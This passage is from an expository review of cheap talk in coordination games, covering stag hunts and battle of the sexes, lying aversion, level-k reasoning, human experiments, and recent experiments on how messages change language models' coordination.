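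This problem is limited in stag hunts. Heller reports earlier proofs that when players have only two actions and many possible messages, every evolutionarily stable outcome is efficient or close to it. An outcome is evolutionarily stable, roughly, if small groups who behave differently can't displace the players who produce it. With three or more actions, inefficient outcomes can be stable no matter how many messages there are.

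### A slight dislike of lying

Demichelis and Weibull explain why some message would go unused. In their model, words have agreed meanings, and players dislike lying but will do it for any gain in payoff, however small. The language must contain a precise message for each action, such as "I will hunt stag", and one that doesn't commit the player to any action.

Suppose every message is in use. All of them must then earn the same, or players would drop the worse ones. The message that promises nothing can never be a lie, so the tie-break against lying turns players away from any message they would have to lie to use. Everyone who says "stag" or "hare" must therefore hunt the animal they named. But when a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets 0 and would do better to switch. This contradiction means that at least one message must go unused, which makes a secret handshake possible.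 Demichelis and Weibull prove that in symmetric two-player coordination games with a single best equilibrium, the efficient outcome is the only evolutionarily stable equilibrium outcome. In Aumann's game, that outcome is both players hunting stag.

A dislike of lying does not by itself lead players to the efficient outcome. Two players can honestly say "I promise nothing" and both hunt hare, which is still an equilibrium. It becomes unstable only when behaviour can drift and a group whose members recognise each other by a "handshake" message can enter. Players can also reach the efficient outcome without honest messages. Two friends may both say "let's meet at the bad restaurant" and go to the good one, each knowing that the other is joking. If one of them says something else, the other gets confused and goes to the bad restaurant, so neither has a reason to drop the joke.

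Heller objects that the result depends on honesty being strictly a tie-breaker. If players instead weigh a small aversion to lying against their earnings, the inefficient pattern in his three-action example survives, except that messages that more often involve lying become a little rarer. Players who send a rarer message meet others sending the same message less often, so they end up with C less often and earn slightly more, which offsets their aversion to lying. He also notes that a tie-breaker unrelated to honesty, such as a slight dislike of a word that is hard to pronounce, would select the efficient outcome just as well.

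Experiments give some support to the idea that people weakly dislike lying. Demichelis and Weibull cite experiments by Gneezy in which the average person avoided lies that brought a small gain and cost someone else a lot. Hurkens and Kartik later showed that the same data fit a population in which some people never lie and others lie whenever it pays. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma experiment, senders usually broke their promises to cooperate, which also suggests that many people lie when it pays. But none of these experiments followed a population long enough to see whether a dislike of lying would move it out of a bad equilibrium.

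### A few steps of reasoning

Drift and selection take time, yet Charness's participants in Barcelona changed partners every round and still used messages effectively within ten rounds. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2010) explain how strangers might use messages effectively at their first meeting. They adapted an approach that Crawford used in 2003 to study deception in hide-and-seek games. It replaces equilibrium with level-*k* reasoning, in which each player thinks a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't understand the payoffs and picks an action at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Level-0 players may exist only in other players' minds. The model also assumes that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from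 lying.

Without talk, everyone from level 1 up hunts hare in Aumann's game, because hare is risk-dominant. The table shows what happens when one player can announce an action.

| Level | As speaker | As listener, on hearing "stag" | As listener, on hearing "hare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Picks an action at random and announces it truthfully | Acts at random | Acts at random |
| 1 | Says "hare" and hunts hare | Hunts stag | Hunts hare |
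| 2 and above | Says "stag" and hunts stag | Hunts stag | Hunts hare |

A level-1 speaker thinks the listener will act at random, so she hunts hare and has no reason to lie about it. A level-1 listener thinks the speaker is a truthful level-0 player and acts on what he hears. A level-2 speaker expects this, so she says "stag" and hunts stag, which gives her 9 instead of the 8 she would get from hunting hare. A level-2 listener expects to hear "hare". If he hears "stag", he concludes that the speaker must be a truthful level-0 player, and hunts stag. He is wrong about her level, but she does hunt stag. If a third of speakers are at level 1 and the rest are higher, two-thirds of pairs hunt stag and the average payoff rises from 7 to about 8.33.

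A "stag" message is thus self-signalling only when the imagined level-0 speaker sends it. For every real speaker, it is self-committing, which is enough in this model. But Ellingsen and Östling show that talk has no effect without the tie-breaking preference for truth, so they too rely on words having their ordinary meaning for somebody.

They also explain why a message might reassure a listener about a partner who has only one sensible choice. In their "vulnerability game", the column player always does better with the action *H*. The row player gets 11 if both choose *H*, 0 from choosing *H* alone, and a safe 10 from the other action. If the row player were certain that the column player is rational, a message would be redundant. But *H* is worth choosing only if the column player chooses it with probability at least 10/11, so a small doubt about the column player's competence is enough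 to make a message useful.

When interests conflict, the same reasoning leads speakers to lie. A speaker who thinks the listener is credulous will say whatever leads the listener to make a mistake that benefits the speaker. Wengström (2008) found signs of this in a price-competition experiment, where people lied to fool others they believed reasoned less deeply. In *Let's talk it over* (2017), Crawford applied level-*k* reasoning to the battle of the sexes and found partial support for Farrell's and Rabin's assumptions about how players use language.

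The model only partly matches how people behave in stag hunts. It implies that a speaker with no second chance to mislead never breaks a "stag" announcement, which is close to what Charness observed. But in the model the speaker chooses her message and her action together, so it shouldn't matter which she records first. Charness's results suggest that it does, though he had few groups to compare. Ellingsen and Östling also caution that their theory describes first encounters, while participants in most experiments play many rounds. They call for direct measurements of what players believe about a level-0 partner.

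### Which explanation fits language models

Language models come close to meeting the rich-language assumption. They learn human language from overlapping collections of text, so an agent that writes "stag" can expect another to understand it without practice. Literal meaning is therefore the most plausible starting point for explaining why models respond to messages in a first round. A natural test is whether the effect disappears when the messages are replaced with meaningless text. But like Calliope, a model that understands an announcement still has to decide whether to believe it.

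How much a preference for truth could help depends on the payoffs. In Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player game, a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. If models have even a slight preference for truth, an agent that plans to hunt hare should say so, and the others could then trust an announcement of stag. With the payoffs Lorè and colleagues used, a hare hunter does gain by lying, so a preference that only breaks ties would not keep it honest. Experimenters can investigate whether models have such a preference by counting how often agents act against their announcements.

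Level-*k* reasoning also makes different predictions for the two games. In the four-player game, an agent that expects each of the others to act at random should hunt hare, so messages could lead it to hunt stag instead. In the game of Lorè and colleagues, the same agent should hunt stag even without messages, as should every agent at a higher level, so talk can't improve their play. If messages do raise joint stag hunting there, the models must not be playing as level-*k* reasoning predicts when they can't talk.

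We don't yet know whether models reason about each other in this way. Comparing play with and without messages can't show whether they do, because several of these explanations predict the same improvement. A better test would use Aumann's payoffs and tell the speaker that its partner will never see the message. A level-2 speaker should then go back to hunting hare, since nobody will act on its words. If it still hunted stag after writing "stag", the cause would probably be the act of writing the message rather than a belief about the listener.

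The evolutionary explanation is the hardest to apply to the existing experiments. The models keep the same parameters throughout a game, and no process replaces unsuccessful agents with copies of successful ones. The models may change their play as they read the record of earlier rounds, but Kim and Sobel's theorem doesn't cover that kind of learning. Something closer to the process in the theorem could occur if developers repeatedly trained or selected agents according to how well they did against each other. The agents would then have plenty of unused words in ordinary language to use as a handshake, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to find one quickly.

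## One speaker or two

So far, Artemis has mostly talked and Calliope has mostly listened. Letting Calliope speak too can help or hurt, depending on what makes coordination hard. In a stag hunt, both players want the same outcome but each fears that the other will play safe, so each can benefit from hearing the other's announcement. In a battle of the sexes, they want different outcomes, and if both speak, they may just repeat their disagreement. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) used this distinction to explain why one speaker had done better in battle-of-the-sexes experiments and two had done better in a stag hunt. The advantage of two speakers has since proved less reliable.

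### Breaking the tie

Suppose Susan would rather go to the fights and Roberto to the ballet, but each would rather join the other than go alone. Each can insist on their own favourite or concede. Susan's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Roberto insists | Roberto concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Susan concedes** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Susan and Roberto match when one insists and the other concedes, and both ways of matching are equilibria. But their positions are identical, so they have no basis in the game for deciding who should concede. Crawford points out that the usual labels, "fights" and "ballet", make this difficulty easy to miss.

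Farrell analysed the problem in 1987, using two firms that each want to enter the same market. He assumed that players with nothing to tell them apart follow the same rule, which must then involve chance. If Roberto insists with probability *p*, insisting is worth 3(1 − *p*) to Susan and conceding is worth *p*. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so *p* = 3/4. The pair then match with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 37.5%. Each expects a payoff of 0.75, less than the 1 from conceding to a partner who insists.

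Farrell then let both players announce simultaneously what they would do. If one says "insist" and the other says "concede", they do as they said. Otherwise, they ignore the messages and go back to random play, which is worth 0.75 to each. If Roberto says "insist" with probability *q*, saying "insist" is worth 0.75*q* + 3(1 − *q*) to Susan, and saying "concede" is worth *q* + 0.75(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* = 0.9. The announcements differ, and so lead to a match, only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In the other 82% of cases, random play produces a match 37.5% of the time, so the players match 48.75% of the time overall.

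Players insist more often in their messages than in their actions because conflicting messages hurt them less. They can still expect a payoff of 0.75 after two conflicting messages, but they get zero from two conflicting actions.

A second round of messages raises the matching rate to 49.98%, but further rounds can never raise it above 50%. A player who says "concede" gets 1 if the partner insists. If both concede, they go on to another round or to random play, either of which is worth less than 1 to each player. A player randomises only if both announcements have the same expected payoff, so neither player can expect more than 1. Each match pays the two players 4 in total, and together they expect at most 2, so they match at most half the time.

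If only Susan can speak, and Roberto believes her, she says "insist", he concedes, and they match every time. Her announcement is both self-committing and self-signalling. Roberto gets 1, slightly more than the 0.975 he could expect from a round of two-way talk, so in this example even the player who can't speak is better off with one speaker.

The closer the players' preferences are, the more two-way talk can achieve. If a match gives *a* to the player who insists and *b* to the one who concedes, the limit is 2*b*/(*a* + *b*). The table repeats the calculation for the payoffs in Crawford's 2017 lecture (2 and 1) and in the language-model experiments below (10 and 7).

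| Payoffs from a match | No talk | One round of simultaneous talk | Limit with more rounds | One speaker, believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 37.5% | 48.75% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 and 1 | 44.4% | 62.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 10 and 7 | 48.4% | 71.2% | 82.4% | 100% |

Two-way talk also works only if the player who concedes gains something. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, calls this assumption crucial to Farrell's model but special. A firm that stays out of a market would ordinarily earn nothing there, whether or not its rival enters. It might prefer the rival to enter if the two also compete in another market and entering raises the rival's costs in that other market. If the conceding firm gained nothing, neither firm would have a reason to announce that it was staying out, and simultaneous messages would achieve nothing.

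### Battle of the sexes in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, had people play a one-shot battle of the sexes under four conditions: no messages, one-way talk, one round of two-way talk and three rounds of two-way talk. Players used their messages to state which action they planned to take. With one speaker, pairs matched 95% of the time, almost always on the speaker's preferred outcome. With two speakers, they matched 55% of the time after one round and 63% after three.

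In their surveys, Crawford gives the rate without talk as 41%, while Ellingsen and Östling give it as 48%. One round of two-way talk therefore added between 7 and 14 percentage points, and one-way talk added about 50.

Crawford considers these results very close to Farrell's predictions. Farrell's model does predict the order of the four conditions. The exact rates are harder to judge because the predicted rates depend on the payoffs, and with payoffs of 3 and 1, no amount of two-way talk could produce 63% in the model. Players could also stay silent, which Farrell's model doesn't allow. Ellingsen and Östling report that 27% of players stayed silent in the two-way condition, compared with 5% in the one-way condition.

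Farrell's model may also underestimate two-way talk because it restricts what players can say. In the 2017 lecture, Crawford suggests that people outside the laboratory probably solve such problems much more efficiently, especially if they can use ordinary language. Susan could then propose the fights this week and the ballet next week, which she can't do if she can only choose between "insist" and "concede".

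In a recent experiment where both players had private information, people also earned more with one-way than with two-way talk, although they were truthful about 80% of the time overall (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025, *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*).

Ellingsen and Östling explain the success of a single speaker without assuming equilibrium. In their level-*k* model, every player at level 1 or above insists as a speaker and concedes as a listener. Without talk, players at odd levels insist and players at even levels concede, so two players at the same level always fail to coordinate.

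Their model also shows when one-way talk can lower average payoffs. Suppose two players who both concede get 2.5 each instead of nothing. Mutual concession isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by insisting, but it gives players more than the average of 2 they get when one insists and the other concedes. One-way talk moves players away from mutual concession, and it lowers average payoffs if everyone is at levels 1 to 3 and fewer than a third are at level 2.

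### Reassurance from both sides

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), the same experimenters then studied games where players agree on the best equilibrium. In the stag hunt, where one action was less risky, nobody reached the efficient equilibrium without talk. Ellingsen and Östling put the rate of reaching it at 53% with one speaker and 91% with two. In another type of game, with a cooperative strategy, one-way talk increased efficient play, but two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failures.

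Level-*k* reasoning offers an explanation for the stag hunt. With one-way talk, a level-1 speaker hears nothing from her partner and hunts hare. With two-way talk, she believes her partner's announcement and acts on it. She picks her own announcement at random because she doesn't know in advance what she will hear. Players at level 2 and above say "stag" and hunt stag whatever they hear, because they expect their own message to persuade their partner.

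With Aumann's payoffs, if only one player can talk and she is at level 1, both players hunt hare. If both can talk, they can miss the efficient equilibrium only when both are at level 1. When a third of players are at level 1 and the rest are at higher levels, adding a second speaker raises joint stag hunting from 67% to 92% and the average payoff from 8.33 to 8.67. The average payoff is higher with two speakers as long as fewer than two-thirds of players are at level 1.

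The drawback of two-way talk is that it can cause two level-1 players to mismatch. If Artemis says "stag" and Calliope says "hare", each acts on the other's message, so Artemis hunts hare and Calliope hunts stag alone. This matters most with payoffs like those Lorè and colleagues gave to language models, where two level-1 players would both hunt stag without talk but would mismatch half the time with two-way talk.

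Extra rounds of messages help in battle of the sexes, but Crawford finds that they give no advantage in a stag hunt, either in theory or in the experiments. Players who have both said "stag" have no disagreement left to settle, and repeating the word doesn't make it more credible because there is no penalty for saying it.

Later evidence on two speakers is mixed. Ellingsen and Östling describe a 2005 experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, who used a stag hunt with somewhat different relative payoffs and found the opposite, that one speaker did better than two. The table shows both comparisons alongside other experiments on people, including Charness's one-way version of the two Manchester games. The figures are rates of joint stag hunting.

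| Experiment | No talk | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Burton, Loomes and Sefton | – | 52% | 34% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 61% | 84% | – |
| Charness, three versions | 16% | 86% | – |
| Manchester game, hare pays a fixed amount | 2% | 72% (Charness) | 70% |
| Manchester game, hare pays more against stag | 5.5% | 84% (Charness) | 18.5% |

One-way talk produced joint stag hunting at least half the time in every experiment, while two-way talk produced it between 18.5% and 91% of the time. Only two studies, one by Cooper and colleagues and one by Burton and colleagues, compared the two in the same laboratory. Both found large differences between sessions, apparently because early rounds influenced what players did later, so a few unusual groups could have affected either study's ranking of one-way and two-way talk.

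The payoffs probably explain part of the disagreement. Hare paid a fixed amount in the stag hunt that Cooper and colleagues used, and Clark and colleagues based their first Manchester game on it. Two-way talk had far less effect in their second game, where hare hunters had a reason to mislead. A second announcement gives little reassurance if a player who plans to hunt hare would make it too.

Burton and colleagues also asked some participants for complete plans. By far the most common plan was to say "stag" and then hunt stag only if the partner had said it too. Under this plan, if either player says "hare", both hunt hare. The plan's popularity also counts against the simple level-*k* model, in which only half of level-1 players would use it. Ellingsen and Östling note that a variant in which players expect a mixture of lower levels fits better.

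An outsider can also be the speaker. Crawford describes an experiment in which Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio publicly suggested an equilibrium to players who couldn't talk to each other. When there were three equally good and symmetric equilibria, suggesting one of them raised coordination from 40% to 98%. Players followed suggestions only 17–25% of the time when the suggested equilibrium was inefficient, and 16% of the time when it was unfair. Yet listeners in battle of the sexes nearly always accepted an unequal outcome when the other player announced it. This may be because a listener who believes the other player's announcement can't do better than concede, whereas an outsider's suggestion doesn't settle what the other player will do.

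### Speaking together or in turn

In these models, two-way talk means that both players send their messages at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that this may look artificial, but they defend it because it keeps the players' positions identical and may capture the idea that both the first and the last speaker have some influence in a real conversation.

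In battle of the sexes, the order of messages makes a large difference. Suppose Susan and Roberto send one message each, with payoffs of 3 and 1 and Farrell's rule for interpreting messages, but Susan goes first. If she says "insist", Roberto gets 1 by answering "concede" but can expect only 0.75 if he answers "insist", because they then play randomly. He therefore concedes, and she gets 3. If she says "concede", he answers "insist" and she gets only 1, so she does better to insist. They match every time, as they would if only Susan could speak, compared with 48.75% of the time when they speak simultaneously.

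In *Cheap-Talk Coordination of Entry by Privately Informed Firms*, Park (2002) found a related advantage for speaking in turn. Cheap talk in that model lets firms with private information coordinate on an efficient outcome in every contingency, and sequential messages can produce a greater variety of efficient outcomes than simultaneous ones.

Order should matter less in a stag hunt because there is no tie to break. Still, if Artemis speaks first and says "hare", Calliope can say "hare" too instead of contradicting her. If Artemis says "stag" and Calliope answers "stag", Artemis also learns that Calliope heard her.

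Experiments on language models can accidentally make agents speak in turn when they were meant to speak simultaneously. This happens if a program calls one agent after the other and includes the first agent's message in the second agent's prompt. Lorè and colleagues avoid this by withholding the first message until the second agent has written its own.

### Language models that want different things

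Early work on battle of the sexes gave language models no way to talk. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models play ten-round games with payoffs of 10 and 7. The experiments date from 2023, and all five models are now far behind the best ones. GPT-4 tended to insist on its own favourite option. It chose that option every round against a program that alternated between the two, so they matched only half the time. Changing the wording, the labels or the payoffs did not make GPT-4 take turns.

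GPT-4 could nevertheless predict its partner's moves. When the experimenters asked it for the program's next move, it got the pattern right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 if it was asked to predict as an outside observer. When they asked for a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and matches rose from 50% to 80%. The same prompt improved coordination in games against people. GPT-4's difficulty was therefore partly in acting on a correct prediction, and a partner's announcement wouldn't necessarily fix that.

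*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on talk. It used the same payoffs and tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with one round or ten. It built on the game-running software introduced in *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which tested battle of the sexes without messages. The prompts made each agent either cooperative or selfish and didn't reveal the partner's personality. In the version with talk, each agent sent the other one message before every choice.

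Messages helped little in battle of the sexes and sometimes seemed to make results worse. Llama 4 earned at least as much with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic, especially in one-round games. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With messages, it improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama 4 improved modestly without messages and declined slightly with them.

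These differences are uncertain because Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration ten times, and their confidence intervals for battle of the sexes are wide. They also found no general rule about which language makes talk useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made Llama 4 more cooperative in Arabic and in most English games but less cooperative in Vietnamese, the only language in which messages seemed to help Llama 4 in battle of the sexes.

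In ten-round English games, the agents' messages were long enough to make a deal, averaging more than 660 characters for Llama 4 and at least 500 for GPT-4o. But length doesn't show whether an agent made a clear announcement or proposed taking turns. Buscemi and colleagues also don't make clear whether the second agent could read the first one's message before writing its own. With these payoffs, Farrell's model predicts that the agents would match 71% of the time if they wrote simultaneously. If they wrote one after the other, then by the argument about Susan and Roberto, they would match every time.

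Without messages, GPT-4o at first matched less often than the 48% expected from random play. Two agents running on the same model face mirror-image versions of the same problem and may well solve it the same way. If both insist on their own preference or both concede, they fail to match, and simultaneous messages can fail for the same reason. Agents with opposite personalities already have some basis for choosing differently. Two copies with the same instructions would have one if only one of them could speak.

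No experiment on language models appears to have compared one-way with two-way talk. Lorè and colleagues include Snowdrift, a game with a similar tie, but both agents always send messages whenever talk is allowed. If one agent plays B and the other plays A, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1, an average of 3. Each also gets 3 if both play A, so breaking the tie wouldn't raise the average payoff above that.

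Battle of the sexes would provide a clearer test. Experimenters could have two copies of a model play it with payoffs of 10 and 7. The predicted matching rates are 48% with no talk, 71% with simultaneous messages, and 100% with either messages in turn or a single speaker. Experimenters should also ask the listener to predict the speaker's choice. If the listener predicts that the speaker will choose the speaker's preferred option but still chooses its own, it has understood the announcement but failed to act on it, much as GPT-4 did with the alternating program.

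## What messages change when language models play a stag hunt

Any estimate of what messages add depends on how the same models play without them, which varies a great deal. Messages can't improve the outcome for a pair that already hunts stag in silence, and they can help the most when a group would otherwise always hunt hare.

### Playing in silence

Affonso provides the broadest data on silent play, covering 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the standard stag hunt, each player got 4 if both hunted stag and 2 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, that player got nothing and the other got 3. The risky version added 1 to every payoff except the lone stag hunter's, which makes hare more attractive to a player unsure of the other's choice. Across six coordination games, a model's choice matched its partner's in 62% to 85% of rounds, depending on the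 model. Affonso concludes that models from different developers coordinate about equally well.

We can't tell from this figure how often anyone hunted stag, because two players who both hunt hare also match. The six games also include matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching, so good players match only half the time. The nine most advanced models faced only fixed programs, such as one that picks the same option every round. A model can score well against these by hunting hare when its opponent does, but two such models might still get stuck on hare together. Affonso has published the choices from every round, so anyone could count how often players chose stag.

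Models differed far more in Affonso's ten cooperation games, where cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But these were games such as prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, and none was a stag hunt, so a model that defects in them may still choose stag.

Lorè and colleagues give separate figures for the stag hunt for only four small models. Without messages, Gemma 2 9B chose stag 91% of the time, Falcon 3 7B 87%, Granite 3.3 8B 57% and Qwen 2.5 7B 48%. The game's payoffs favour stag even for an agent with no idea what its partner will do, so fear of hunting alone poorly explains the two low scores. Qwen and Granite scored low because 88% of Qwen agents and 66% of Granite agents changed their action after every round of a ten-round game.

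Qwen switched its choice at 93% of opportunities, a pattern that random choice can't produce. An agent that independently picks stag with probability *p* in each round switches between consecutive rounds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%.

Each pair consisted of two copies of the same model, which gave the agents a shared pattern to follow, and they often alternated between stag and hare in step. Two agents that alternate in step average 3 points a round. Two that alternate out of step average 1.5, because they take turns hunting stag alone. Qwen agents averaged 2.61, roughly what one would expect if three-quarters of the pairs were in step. A pair in step matches in every round and would get a perfect score for coordination, but it spends half the game in the worse equilibrium, joint hare.

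The alternation had little to do with the stag hunt's risks. Qwen also switched actions at 99.8% of opportunities in Harmony, a game where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Lorè and colleagues suggest that a model may avoid repeating the letter it last wrote. They didn't vary how the earlier rounds were presented to test this, and they always labelled the actions A and B, in that order.

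### One word among four players

Communication had much more room to improve results in the four-player stag hunt that Madmoun and Lahlou designed. They used Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind today's best models, and randomly assigned them to player positions. Mixed groups had one agent from each of the four model families, and the other groups had two agents from each of two families. Games lasted three rounds, and in half of the conditions each agent broadcast one word before every choice.

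| Group | Cooperation without messages | With messages, January 2026 version | With messages, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different families | 0% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 50.0% | 100% |

Madmoun and Lahlou's March 2026 abstract still gives 48.3% for mixed groups. The later version roughly doubles both figures for play with messages, without explanation, and leaves the figures for silent play unchanged.

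Payoffs in the earlier version support the correction. With messages, the groups made up of pairs earned an average of 30.0 points with a standard deviation of zero. Three rounds of successful stag hunting pay exactly 30, and no other outcome pays as much. Every agent in these groups must therefore have hunted stag every time, so the rate should be 100%, not 50.0%. The error may have come from a program that counted each word and each action as separate decisions, which would halve the rate because only the action can be a stag hunt.

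The correction also changes the conclusion about how messages affected the pairs. Madmoun and Lahlou concluded from the original figures, 52.2% before talk and 50.0% after, that talk hadn't made these agents try for stag more often and had only stopped them from trying when they would fail. The corrected figures show that talk nearly doubled how often they tried for stag.

The results without messages are harder to interpret. The 0% for mixed groups could mean that all four models failed to cooperate, or that only one did, if the rate counts rounds in which the whole group hunted stag. Suppose three of the models hunt stag without messages and the fourth always hunts hare. Every mixed group then fails because it includes the hare hunter. Three of the six possible pairs of model families leave out the hare hunter, so about half of the groups made up of two families succeed.

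The payoffs also fit this account. Each member of a successful group gets 30 points. In a failed group, the two hare hunters get 9 each and the two stag hunters get nothing, for an average of 4.5. The average across both kinds of group is 17.25, close to the 17.9 that Madmoun and Lahlou report. The predicted average would be slightly higher if stag hunters gave up on stag after a failed round.

If the rate instead counts individual choices, no agent in a silent mixed group ever hunted stag, and it is puzzling that agents in the other groups did so half the time. The prompt doesn't identify the other players' models, and there is no history in the first round, so a given model starts with the same text in both kinds of group. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family share behavioural patterns that help them coordinate, but a shared tendency to hunt stag should show up in mixed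 groups too. The two settings may have differed in some other way, such as the exact models used. On the first account, messages in mixed groups had to change the choice of only one model in four.

The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents first tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which Madmoun and Lahlou judged less effective because they don't name an action. "Hunt" is especially unhelpful because it appears in both options, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare".

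The prompts differed in more than the chance to speak. The prompt for messages included the hint about coordination, and only the silent prompt said that the game would last ten rounds. A longer game gives an agent more reason to risk an early stag hunt, so the stated length probably didn't cause the silent groups to fail. The result has some support from El Mir and colleagues' later trials of the same game, in which all members of honest groups hunted stag together in 77% of rounds.

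Madmoun and Lahlou also write that GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, showed the same pattern. But those models played a different game, with different incentives to cooperate than a stag hunt.

### More cooperation, and possibly less money

In this public goods game with punishment, each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a common pot. The program multiplies the pot and divides it equally. Players then see what everyone contributed and can pay one token to take three from another player.

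With a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token produces 1.6 for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so contributing is a sacrifice, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With a multiplier of 4.0, the contributor gets the whole token back and each of the others gets one too, so a selfish player is indifferent between contributing and holding back.

| Multiplier | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
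|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

Messages raised contributions at both multipliers, but payoffs rose at 4.0 and fell at 1.6. Madmoun and Lahlou say payoffs fell because agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

These payoffs are hard to compare because they appear to cover different numbers of rounds. At a multiplier of 4.0, full contribution earns each player 80 tokens a round, or 800 over the intended ten rounds. The reported 480.0 is exactly what a player would earn in six rounds. To earn 480 in ten rounds, each player would have had to lose 32 tokens a round to punishment even though everyone contributed everything. The silent groups, with a contribution rate of 55%, earned 53 tokens a round before punishment, so they needed at least nine rounds to reach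 457.9.

If the groups with messages played six rounds and the silent groups ten, the result at 1.6 would reverse, and the payoff per round would be 21.3 with messages and 18.4 without. Punishment would have cost each player about 7.3 tokens a round in both conditions, so there would be no sign that talk provoked more of it. Elsewhere, Madmoun and Lahlou describe one public goods stage as lasting three rounds in one place and six in another, which makes a mix-up over game length more plausible. The claim that talk lowered the agents' payoffs depends on the number of rounds in a way that the rise in contributions doesn't, so it shouldn't carry much weight until someone checks the game logs.

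The tests with OpenAI's models used the 4.0 multiplier. Contributions rose from 0% without messages to 100% with them, and payoffs rose from 192.1 to 480.0. But the agents gave up nothing by contributing, so the result is weak evidence on whether messages can overcome a temptation to free-ride.

### Steadier play in four small models

Lorè and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 19,200 pairs of agents. Each of their four models played four games (the prisoner's dilemma, Snowdrift, the stag hunt and Harmony) under six descriptions of the situation, which included a neutral one, a rivalry between firms, a friendship, a work team and relations between nations. Each combination had 100 pairs with messages and 100 without. Agents in the pairs with messages could exchange one short sentence before each choice, but they were instructed not to reveal what they planned to do.

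The main outcome was switching, the share of adjacent rounds in which an agent changed its action. Messages cut it from 63.8% to 18.9% overall. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, switching fell significantly in 71 after correction for multiple testing and rose in five. A low switching rate isn't necessarily a good result, since two agents that hunt hare for ten rounds never switch. But with messages, both agents also chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often across the four games.

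In the stag hunt, joint stag hunting rose from 55.9% of rounds without messages to 82.5% with them. Joint hare hunting fell from 14.6% to 4.2%, and rounds in which one agent hunted stag alone fell from 29.6% to 13.3%. The average payoff rose from 3.38 to 4.37 out of a possible 5.

| Model | Stag choices: silent / messages | Switching: silent / messages | Payoff per round: silent / messages |
|---|---|---|---|
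| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.9% / 92.4% | 93.3% / 10.1% | 2.61 / 4.57 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 57.2% / 85.7% | 80.5% / 14.7% | 2.40 / 4.22 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 86.5% / 86.2% | 25.1% / 24.6% | 4.12 / 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.9% / 92.3% | 16.7% / 11.5% | 4.40 / 4.55 |

Nearly all of the change came from the two models that alternated when playing without messages. Falcon and Gemma already hunted stag most of the time, and messages did not clearly change how often they did. Messages made Gemma's play less steady when the prompt described the agents as friends or teammates, the two settings where one might have expected talk to help most.

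Messages probably improved Qwen's play in the stag hunt by correcting its alternation, rather than by giving each agent enough confidence in the other to hunt stag, as in a textbook case of cheap talk. They raised Qwen's cooperative choices by 44 percentage points in the stag hunt, 44 in Harmony, 42 in Snowdrift and 47 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Harmony, an agent should cooperate whatever it believes about its partner, so it doesn't need reassurance. Since messages had the same effect there as in the stag hunt, they probably fixed the same fault in both games.

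Random sampling does not explain the alternation either. In an earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) tested the same four models and six descriptions in the prisoner's dilemma. They measured how far average cooperation in each round strayed from a smooth trend, and found that messages made play significantly steadier in 17 of 24 cases. When they set the temperature to 0, which removes almost all randomness, Granite still swung back and forth without messages under all six descriptions, and Qwen did so under five. Messages stopped the swings completely in most of these cases and greatly reduced them in the others. Falcon and Gemma were perfectly steady without messages at this setting, and messages made them less steady only when the prompt described a friendship.

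The prompts' wording made some difference. After a light rewording, messages made 15 of the 24 cases significantly steadier. After a heavier one, they made 12 significantly steadier and one significantly less steady.

Lorè and Heydari also tried one-word messages. Play between pairs still became steadier in 13 of 24 cases. But in networks of 50 agents, single words sometimes made play more erratic than silence, most clearly for Gemma. One word had been enough for Madmoun and Lahlou's agents, who each made a single choice and could name it. In the networks, an agent chose a separate action for each neighbour but had to send the same word to all of them.

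### What a message says and the mere presence of text

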